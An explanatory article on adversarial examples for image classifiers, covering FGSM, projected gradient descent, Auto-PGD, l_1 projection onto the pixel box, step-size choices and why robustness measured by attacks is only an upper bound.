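# Projected Gradient Descent, Gaussian-Smoothed Variants and the Carlini and Wagner Attack

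## What is an adversarial example, and what counts as a successful attack?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. The attacker changes each pixel by an amount too small to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly assigns the altered copy to another class. Projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack are two standard algorithms for computing these changes. Researchers run them mostly against their own models, to measure how much tampering a model withstands. They also use them in adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs paired with the correct labels.

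Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, though NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces attacks of this kind on spam filters back to 2004. The result was strange because small adversarial changes did more harm than much larger random noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

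### From pixels to a loss

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of pixel intensities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, written $Z_1(x), \dots, Z_k(x)$ for k classes, and the predicted class is the one with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities:

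$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

Training uses a single number to measure how badly the network did on an input x whose true class is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class: $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$, where θ denotes the network's parameters.

Suppose a network assigns logits of 2, 1 and −1 to three classes, and the first class is the true one. The probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.35. The margin, meaning the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, is 1. If a small change to the image moves the logits to 1.2, 1.5 and −1, the margin falls to −0.3, so the network picks the second class, and the loss rises to 0.90. A higher loss usually comes with a smaller margin, but not always. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give a loss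 of 0.92, which is higher than 0.90, yet the network still picks the first class. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy is therefore optimizing a proxy for misclassification.

Training holds the images fixed and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ to find a change in θ that lowers the loss. An attack instead holds the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation can compute either gradient.

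### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it output a particular class t. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. Sometimes only errors in one direction matter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker wants a malicious program to pass as benign but has little reason to make a benign program look malicious.

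PGD and the CW attack are both white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. Few real attackers have that much access. Researchers grant it anyway, following cryptography, where designers assume that the adversary knows the algorithm because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret leaks.

A black-box attacker has less information, often only the model's answers to queries and sometimes not even those. One option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes adversarial examples on a different model, to which they have full access, and submits them to the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that this works surprisingly often, though the success rate varies. Examples computed against a simple linear digit classifier caused 48.1% errors in a network with two hidden layers, while random noise about twice as large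 caused 5%. Examples transferred between that network and a wider one of the same design caused only 6.6% errors.

### How large is a perturbation?

The perturbation δ is whatever the attacker adds to x, and "small" needs a measure. Three are common:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the l_2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the l_∞ norm is the largest absolute change. For a four-pixel image and δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0), the three norms are 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04.

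Real images have many more pixels, so a perturbation can be large in one norm and small in another. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If these values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an l_∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most eight of the original steps. (Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8.) An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l_∞ norm of 0.031, an l_2 norm of 1.74 and an l_1 norm of 96. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation with a norm of 1 in all three, which is about 32 times the l_∞ budget but smaller than the first perturbation in l_2. Readers therefore need to know both the norm and the pixel scale to interpret a value of ε.

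Whatever the norm, x + δ must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. A budget can be too large to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

None of these norms tracks human perception well, and real attackers have no reason to stay within the limits they set. Carlini and colleagues still defend them because they are precise enough to test and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, though passing doesn't guarantee that it will withstand those conditions.

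### Two ways to pose the problem

One version fixes the budget and asks for the worst that fits inside it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The other fixes the outcome and asks for the smallest change that brings it about:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_i Z_i(x+\delta) \ne y$$

with "= t" in place of "≠ y" for a targeted attack. PGD addresses the first problem, by taking repeated gradient steps and pulling each one back inside the budget. The CW attack addresses the second, by trading the size of the perturbation against a penalty for not yet succeeding. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, call the two families FixedBudget and MinNorm.

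Solving the second problem exactly for every test image also gives the model's accuracy under attack at any fixed budget, which is what people usually want to learn from the first. Suppose that for five test images the smallest successful perturbations are 0, 1/255, 3/255, 9/255 and 20/255, where 0 means that the model already gets the untouched image wrong. Accuracy without any attack is then 80%. At a budget of 8/255, the model gets three of the five images wrong, so its robust accuracy is 40%. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget ε gives a curve that starts at the clean accuracy and falls, and an attack with a fixed budget gives one point on that curve.

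Robust accuracy is an average over test images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries (2026)* argues that a figure such as 90% at 4/255 gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

True robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no successful perturbation exists within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation of 3,072 numbers, so in practice people run an attack and count the inputs that survive it. Each success is conclusive, because the adversarial example is there to inspect. Each failure has two possible explanations: there was nothing to find, or the attack missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure:

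$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy measured with any one attack}$$

The error always makes the model look better than it is, and a larger test set does not remove it. Random testing helps little too. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure.

A defence's accuracy can be much lower under a strong attack than under a weak one. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) applied stronger attacks to defences that had done well in their original evaluations. One, which cleaned up images before classifying them, fell from 75% accuracy to 0% on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255. Another fell from 75% to under 10% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues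 started at 47% and barely dropped. Ranking the defences by their original accuracy would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) tests whether an attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. The test keeps all of a defended network except its last layer, then trains a new last layer to separate points well inside the allowed ball around an image from points on the ball's edge. Every edge point is then an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds none is too weak. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because an attack may find the planted examples and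 still miss natural ones.

A lower bound on robustness requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget succeeds. Such proofs exist for some networks, but they are much harder to obtain than attack results, so most published robustness figures are based on attacks.

### One linear step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest gradient attack shows how an upper bound goes wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replace the loss near x with a straight-line approximation, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

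$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g \cdot \delta$$

Under an l_∞ budget, each pixel value can change by up to ε independently of the others, so we maximise the right-hand side by moving every value by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which requires one gradient computation. Under the approximation, it raises the loss by ε times the l_1 norm of g.

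That prediction also explains why tiny changes can have a large effect. Consider a linear score over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, where every weight has magnitude m. Shifting each value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by about 96m. If the signs of the shifts are random, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 1.7m. For logistic regression, where the score is linear, FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation of size ε. With ε = 0.25, it raised one such classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

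A deep network's loss is curved, so the gradient at x describes it accurately only near x. Suppose that along some direction the loss is 1 − t + 300t³, for t between −0.1 and 0.1. The slope at t = 0 is −1, so FGSM, which tries to increase the loss, jumps to t = −0.1, where the loss has fallen from 1 to 0.8. At t = 0.1 the loss is 1.2. Smaller steps from t = 0 would also move towards negative t, and they would raise the loss only to about 1.02 before stalling at a local maximum.

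The same gap appears in real networks. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, attacked undefended networks, and Mądry and colleagues compared three kinds of training. The table gives the accuracy that remained after the attacks.

| Network | Source | l_∞ budget | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
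| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | Lee and Chandrakasan | 4/255 | 91.65% | 21.90% | 0.02% |
| House numbers (SVHN), ordinary training | Lee and Chandrakasan | 4/255 | 95.42% | 49.74% | 4.06% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on FGSM examples | Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on PGD examples | Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

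If we tested only with FGSM, the undefended house-number network would seem half robust. More oddly, the network in the fourth row scores higher under FGSM than on clean images, yet PGD reduces its accuracy to zero.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how training against a single-step attack goes wrong. A network can achieve a low loss on single-step examples by becoming robust, or by making its loss so sharply curved around the training images that a single gradient step fails to find a damaging perturbation. They found the second in an ImageNet network trained against a close relative of FGSM. Its gradients were larger on average than an ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), but the cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly, fell from an already low 0.13 to 0.02. Single-step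 examples computed on the network itself caused 26.6% errors, while examples computed on a different, undefended network caused 36.3%. An attacker with full access should not do worse than one without it. When one does, the likely explanation is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead an attack to them.

Training against PGD has roughly the opposite effect on the loss. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa (2018)* reports that adversarial training flattens the loss around the data, which makes simple attacks perform much closer to elaborate ones. In the last row of the table, the difference between FGSM and PGD falls to about ten percentage points, which is still enough to change how two defences rank.

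## How does projected gradient descent search inside an l_p ball?

FGSM takes a single step of size ε, using the gradient at the original image. An attack can instead take a short step, recompute the gradient at the new point, and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) did this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* and called it the basic iterative method. Starting from the original image, they changed each pixel value by 1/255 per step and then clipped it to within ε of its original value. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, this produced better adversarial images than FGSM when ε was below 48/255. FGSM did as well at larger ε, but by then people could not recognise its images either.

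In 2017 Mądry and colleagues gave the loop its current form. They treated it as projected gradient descent, a standard method for constrained optimisation, and started it from random points in the ball. The name is slightly misleading because the attack ascends the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, but *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) notes that people still call it PGD.

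### The algorithm

Write $g_t = \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)$ for the gradient at the current point. One iteration of PGD is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \alpha\, s(g_t)\big)$$

where α is the step size, s(g) is a direction of length 1 in the chosen norm, and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest allowed perturbation. In full, for an l_∞ budget:

1. **Start.** Draw each entry of δ_0 independently and uniformly between −ε and ε, and clip x + δ_0 to valid pixel values.
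2. **Gradient.** Run x + δ_t through the network, compute the loss, and backpropagate to the input.
3. **Step.** Add α to every entry where the gradient is positive and subtract α where it is negative.
4. **Projection.** Cut any entry of δ above ε back to ε, and raise any entry below −ε to −ε.
5. **Pixel range.** Clip x + δ so that every value lies between 0 and 1.
6. **Stopping.** Repeat lines 2 to 5 for T iterations, or until the model misclassifies the image.
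7. **Restarts.** If the attack has failed, go back to line 1 with a new random start, as often as the computing budget allows.

For a targeted attack, the loss uses the target class t in place of y, and each step aims to decrease the loss. Kurakin and colleagues used a version of this on ImageNet, targeting the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, because an untargeted attack there often only changes the prediction to a similar class, such as another breed of sled dog. The update doesn't require a classifier. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) applies it to models that answer questions about images, with a loss that depends on the image and a fixed text prompt.

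The random start is the only random part of the search, so without it a restart would repeat the previous run exactly. It can help on the earlier curve, 1 − t + 300t³ for t between −0.1 and 0.1, where small steps from t = 0 stall at a local maximum. Any start above t = 0.033 leads to the true maximum at t = 0.1. A uniform random start lands in that region one time in three, so ten independent starts all miss it with a probability of about 1.7%. There is no such guarantee for real networks, because nobody knows how large the region of successful starts is or whether there is one.

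For an l_2 budget, *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026), which attacks radio receivers, draws a Gaussian vector and rescales it to length ε, so the search begins on the surface of the ball. In high dimensions, this differs little from a uniform draw inside the ball, because the volume concentrates near the surface. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, half of the l_2 ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.023% of its radius.

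The stopping rule matters less, but it can cause mistakes. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) stops at the first misclassification, which saves computation. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) runs all 20 iterations from a single start to follow the search path. When the number of iterations is fixed, the last point may not be the best, because a step can lower the loss. The point with the highest cross-entropy is not always misclassified either. A careful implementation therefore checks the predicted class at every iteration and keeps any misclassified point.

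Each iteration requires one forward and one backward pass, so 10 starts of 20 steps require 200 of each per image. An image counts as robust only if no run makes the network misclassify it, so more restarts can only lower the measured robust accuracy. For the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained, the drop was two or three percentage points.

### The same loop inside training

Mądry and colleagues wanted a strong attack mainly in order to train against it. They wrote adversarial training as a single problem with a maximum nested inside a minimum:

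$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack with a fixed budget. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the worst-case perturbed version of each image. In practice, training runs PGD on every image in a batch and then updates the parameters with the gradient computed at the attacked images.

That update needs justification because the worst perturbation shifts when the parameters change. Danskin's theorem justifies it under suitable conditions, by showing that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient taken at the maximising point, with that point held fixed. The conditions fail for real networks, whose loss is not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. Mądry and colleagues still used the update and saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training. They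 used only one random start per image, since each image gets a new one the next time it comes up.

Random starts can also help prevent gradient masking during training. The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* warns that if every attack begins at the training image, the network can learn a loss that is shallow at that point and steep close by, as Tramèr and colleagues had found after single-step training. Fixed starts don't always cause this. In the tutorial's example, a small network trained on handwritten digits against 20-step PGD from a fixed start, with ε = 0.1, has an error of 2.83% under that attack, compared with 71% after ordinary training. A longer attack with random starts raises the error only to 2.84%.

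### The steepest step in each norm

The direction s(g) depends on the norm that measures the step. Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so a step d changes it by about g · d. The lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, define the PGD direction as the one that maximises this product among all vectors of a given size:

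$$\max_{\|d\|_p \le \alpha} \; g \cdot d$$

Under l_∞, the answer is the FGSM step with α in place of ε: $d = \alpha\operatorname{sign}(g)$, with a gain of $\alpha\|g\|_1$.

Under l_2, the product equals the lengths of g and d multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is largest when the two vectors point in the same direction, so the best step is $d = \alpha g / \|g\|_2$, and the gain is $\alpha\|g\|_2$. Code usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator in case the gradient is zero.

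Under l_1, the absolute changes to the entries can sum to at most α. Changing entry i by one unit can raise the loss by $|g_i|$ to first order, so the best step changes only the entry j with the largest $|g_j|$. The step is α times the sign of $g_j$ in that entry and zero elsewhere, and the gain is $\alpha \max_i |g_i|$.

Take an input with two values, a gradient of (3, −1) and a step that uses a whole budget of 0.1:

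| Norm | Best step | Gain in the linearised loss |
|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| l_2 | (0.095, −0.032) | 0.1 × √10 = 0.316 |
| l_1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.3 |

The order of the gains reflects only the sizes of the balls. At equal radius, the l_1 ball fits inside the l_2 ball, which fits inside the l_∞ ball. If an input had 3,072 values and every gradient entry had magnitude 1, a budget of ε would give a gain of 3,072ε in the l_∞ ball, about 55ε in the l_2 ball and ε in the l_1 ball. Researchers compensate by using a different budget for each norm. For CIFAR-10, they typically use 8/255 for l_∞ and 0.5 for l_2, and often 12 for l_1.

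### Projecting back into the ball

If a step moves the perturbation outside the ball, the projection replaces it with the nearest perturbation inside. Distance here is Euclidean, even when the ball is defined by another norm.

For the l_∞ ball, the projection clips each entry separately:

$$\Pi_\infty(\delta)_i = \min(\max(\delta_i, -\varepsilon),\, \varepsilon)$$

For the l_2 ball, it shrinks the whole vector to length ε and keeps its direction:

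$$\Pi_2(\delta) = \delta \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

For the l_1 ball, it subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every entry and sets to zero any entry smaller than λ. This operation is called soft-thresholding:

$$\Pi_1(\delta)_i = \operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\,\max(|\delta_i| - \lambda,\, 0)$$

If δ is already inside the ball, λ is zero. Otherwise λ takes the value that makes the projection's l_1 norm exactly ε, which an algorithm can find by sorting the entries. For example, if δ = (0.12, −0.05, 0.01) and ε = 0.1, then λ = 0.035 and the projection is (0.085, −0.015, 0). The smallest entry becomes zero, which is why l_1 attacks tend to leave most of an image unchanged.

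In this example, the l_∞ version takes three steps of 0.04 from zero, with ε = 0.1 and a constant gradient of (3, −1).

| Step | Before projection | After projection | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.04, −0.04) | (0.04, −0.04) | 0.16 |
| 2 | (0.08, −0.08) | (0.08, −0.08) | 0.32 |
| 3 | (0.12, −0.12) | (0.10, −0.10) | 0.40 |

The third step overshoots by 0.02 in each entry, and the projection removes the excess. Further steps change nothing. FGSM would have reached the same corner in one step, because the gradient of a linear loss is the same everywhere. If the loss is instead nonlinear and its gradient at the corner is (2, 1), a fourth step moves to (0.14, −0.06), which the projection maps to (0.10, −0.06). The first entry stays at its limit while the second moves back along the edge of the square, a correction FGSM cannot make because it uses only one gradient.

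### The pixel range

The allowed set is the part of the ball where x + δ is a valid image. Projecting onto this set is simple under l_∞ because each pixel value has its own interval, from the larger of 0 and x_i − ε to the smaller of 1 and x_i + ε, and clipping to that interval gives the nearest allowed point. For a value of 0.98 and a budget of 8/255, the interval runs from 0.949 to 1. Kurakin and colleagues had already combined both limits in one clipping formula. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that this formula is the exact projection.

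With an l_1 or l_2 budget, all the pixels share a single budget, and projecting onto the ball before clipping to the pixel range can waste some of it. Suppose two pixels have values 0.95 and 0.5, the budget is 0.3, and a step has taken the perturbation to (0.4, 0.3). The first pixel can rise by only 0.05 before it reaches the maximum of 1. Projecting onto the ball leaves it with a larger increase than that, and clipping then removes the excess without making it available to the second pixel.

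| Norm | Project, then clip | Budget used | Nearest allowed point | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | (0.05, 0.10) | 0.15 | (0.05, 0.25) | 0.30 |
| l_2 | (0.05, 0.18) | 0.19 | (0.05, 0.296) | 0.30 |

In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) proved that under l_1 the shortcut never lands farther from the original image than the exact projection does, and that under mild conditions it lands strictly closer. An attack that uses the shortcut therefore cannot reach parts of the allowed set. They expect the effect to be largest for l_1 because l_1 budgets are so large. A budget of 12, for example, is enough to change a dozen values from black to white.

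Their remedy is to project onto the intersection directly. If $r_i$ is the room that pixel value i has left in the direction of its change, the exact projection is

$$\Pi(\delta)_i = \operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\,\min\big(\max(|\delta_i| - \lambda,\, 0),\; r_i\big)$$

with λ again zero if the budget isn't exceeded and otherwise set so that the total is ε. Sorting still finds λ, in time proportional to d log d for d pixel values, which is no worse than for the l_1 ball alone.

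The pixel range also changes the steepest l_1 step. Each value can change by at most 1, so the best step pushes the value with the largest gradient to the end of its range, then the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. Croce and Hein calculated that on a random image this changes more than 2ε values on average. At ε = 12 that is more than 24 of the 3,072 values, which would still be very slow for an attack with only 100 iterations.

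The l_1-APGD attack begins by changing the fifth of the values with the largest gradients, all by the same amount. Later it changes fewer values, two thirds as many as the best perturbation so far alters. The step size starts at ε and shrinks while that number holds steady. The full attack also begins its search in balls larger than the allowed one, spending 30% of its iterations at radius 3ε, 30% at 2ε and the rest at ε. Each time the radius shrinks, it projects its best result onto the smaller ball. Good points on the thin edges of the small ball should be easier to approach from the interior of a larger one.

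Croce and Hein compared this with SLIDE, an older l_1 version of PGD that updates a fixed share of the values, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 100 iterations and ε = 12. For a network trained to resist l_∞ attacks, robust accuracy was 14.2% under SLIDE and 8.0% under the new attack. For one trained against l_2 attacks, it was 32.3% and 27.1%. The new attack was the strongest of six white-box attacks on 11 of 12 networks. On the twelfth, which is known for gradient masking, robust accuracy was 41.4% under the new attack, 33.3% under SLIDE and 20.2% under a black-box attack that doesn't use gradients. The improvement over SLIDE cannot be credited to the projection alone, since the step rule and the schedule also changed, but using the exact projection in the older attacks strengthened them in almost every case.

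### Choosing the step size

Under l_∞, T steps of size α can move a pixel value by at most αT. A total movement of ε is enough to reach the edge of the ball from the original image, but a random start may place a value at one edge when the best perturbation is at the opposite edge, 2ε away. When Mądry and colleagues tested their networks over a range of budgets, they used 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100 so that the attack could reach the boundary from any starting point and still have some movement left. With ε = 8/255, each step is a fifth of a pixel level.

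Published settings differ a good deal in the total distance they permit:

| Setting | Start | Step size | Steps | Greatest total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM, as Tao and colleagues describe it | Original image | ε/T | T | ε |
| Kurakin and colleagues, ε = 8/255 | Original image | 1/255 | 10 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, handwritten digits, ε = 0.3 | Random | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε |
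| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training, ε = 8/255 | Random | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, range of budgets | Random | 2.5ε/100 | 100 | 2.5ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 test, ε = 8/255 | Random | 2/255 | 20 | 5ε |
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | Random | 0.25ε | 20 | 5ε |

In the first row, a pixel reaches the edge of the ball only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. In the third row, a value that starts at −0.3 cannot rise above +0.1.

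Larger steps let the search reach farther but make it less precise. Suppose a single pixel has loss −(δ − 0.03)², which is largest at δ = 0.03. Starting from zero, signed steps of 0.04 alternate between 0.04 and 0 forever. At the extreme, steps of 2ε move every pixel all the way to an edge of the ball, so the search visits only corners. A fixed step size therefore doesn't guarantee convergence even on the simplest problems, where ordinary gradient methods with shrinking steps converge.

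Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduce Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks progress at points set by the total number of iterations. For 100 iterations, these are the 22nd, 41st, 57th, 70th, 80th, 87th, 93rd and 99th. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was left unchanged at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. It also adds momentum, so each move carries over part of the previous one.

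Auto-PGD was compared with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for l_∞ robustness. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The fixed setting that was most often best was ε/4 with momentum. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under that setting and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. This difference is small, and the main benefit of Auto-PGD is probably that the step size doesn't have to be tuned for each new defence. Most of the networks on which Auto-PGD lost had masked gradients, and the 2ε step worked best on those.

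Chiang and colleagues drew a separate step size for every pixel at every step, uniformly between 0 and twice the chosen value, so the average stayed at that value. This breaks up cycles like the one above. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, 20 steps of this variant reduced robust accuracy to 45.92%, compared with 47.04% for ordinary PGD. With 100 steps the gap shrank to 45.20% against 45.29%. Chiang and colleagues also found that tuning PGD's fixed step size made it stronger than it was with the original settings, so some of the advantage at 20 steps may come from a weak baseline.

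### Why do signed steps work so well?

The l_2 step discards the size of the gradient but keeps the proportions between pixels. The signed step discards the proportions too, so two pixels change by the same amount even if one has a thousand times the other's influence on the loss. Chiang and colleagues wrote that the success of signed gradients had "puzzled the robustness community since its discovery".

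As derived above, the sign gives the best step on a linear loss under an l_∞ budget. A signed step followed by clipping is still the best available move, because each pixel goes as far in the direction set by the sign as the step size and the ball allow. This argument covers only one step on a linear loss, so it is little help in predicting where 20 steps on a curved loss will end.

Signed steps also make the step size easier to set, which is why Mądry and colleagues chose them. Gradients with respect to pixels are often tiny, and their size varies between images and between networks. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tuned a version of PGD that adds the raw gradient, and they had to search step sizes from 1 to beyond 30,000 on images whose values run from 0 to 1.

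Fixed-length steps also keep the search moving where the loss is almost flat. The tutorial *Part 4 general steepest descent* describes this as a general advantage of such methods, and Chiang and colleagues suggest that it helps attacks escape poor solutions where gradients are small. This doesn't work when a gradient is exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero.

Tao and colleagues describe the signed step as an ordinary gradient step in which each pixel has its own step size, α divided by the magnitude of that pixel's current gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser for training neural networks, scales its steps in a similar way but uses running averages of past gradients. Without the averaging, it would reduce to the sign. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same comparison and concludes that either kind of step works and the choice is mostly empirical.

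Yang and colleagues compared signed steps with raw gradient steps by running seven of each on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255, with step sizes tuned separately. With signed steps, 86.9% of pixel values ended at the edge of the ball and robust accuracy was 43.19%. With raw gradients, only 59.1% of the values reached the edge, many stayed at zero, and robust accuracy was 44.54%. They concluded that signed steps work better because they move more pixels to the boundary. They support this with a theorem for a network with one hidden layer, but the theorem only shows that a larger move raises the upper limit on how much the loss can rise in a step, not that the loss will rise more.

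Their own alternative suggests that the explanation is incomplete. It keeps an unclipped copy of the perturbation, adds the raw gradient to that copy, and clips only to produce a valid image for the next gradient or the final output. A pixel that many gradients have pushed outwards then needs a strong push the other way before it moves back. Only 70.6% of pixel values finished at the edge, yet robust accuracy fell to 42.88%, lower than with signed steps. Clipping after every step therefore seems to cause part of the trouble with raw gradients in ordinary PGD, because it erases the record of how hard each pixel was pushed.

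Plain raw gradients gave a weaker attack than signed steps in 15 of 19 combinations of network and budget across three datasets. The difference was usually under two percentage points, but it reached 4.9. The unclipped version was stronger than signed PGD in 17 cases, by at most 1.15 points, and tied in the other two. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists other methods that drop the sign, several of them designed to make adversarial examples transfer better between models. Signed steps are evidently not necessary for a strong l_∞ attack, although replacing them has so far improved white-box attacks only slightly.

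## How reliably does projected gradient descent find the worst perturbation?

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning one that uses only the loss and its gradient. They conjectured that no other first-order attack would find much higher losses than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand the others too. They drew an analogy with cryptography, where designers only try to stop attackers with limited computing power. Since nearly everyone in machine learning optimises with gradients, they thought it reasonable to limit the attacker to gradients as well.

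The conjecture predicts only that other gradient attacks will fail where PGD fails. Even if it is true, there could still be adversarial examples that gradient attacks don't find.

### The evidence from restarts

Mądry and colleagues took five images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and ran PGD on each image from 100,000 random starts. They tested both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers.

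The runs ended at different points, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped along the straight line between two endpoints, so these were separate local maxima with similar loss.

If a higher peak attracts more than 0.003% of random starts, the chance that 100,000 starts all miss it is below 5%. But even a wide region can fill far less of the ball than that, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels. A region that spans 98% of the ball's width along every pixel fills only $0.98^{784}$ of its volume, or about one part in 7.6 million, so 100,000 starts have roughly a 1.3% chance of landing in it even once. Mądry and colleagues accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist and argued only that they would be hard to find with first-order methods.

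### How much did PGD miss?

Their own results for MNIST, at an l_∞ budget of 0.3, show that the amount of searching matters:

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The shortest PGD attack lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and the longest by 9.5, so the shortest failed on about four in ten of the images that the longest caused the model to misclassify. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, robust accuracy was 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20.

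This is compatible with the narrow range of losses. With two classes, the network misclassifies an input once the cross-entropy exceeds 0.69. Two runs that end at 0.66 and 0.72 have reached local maxima of nearly the same height, but only the second has produced an adversarial example.

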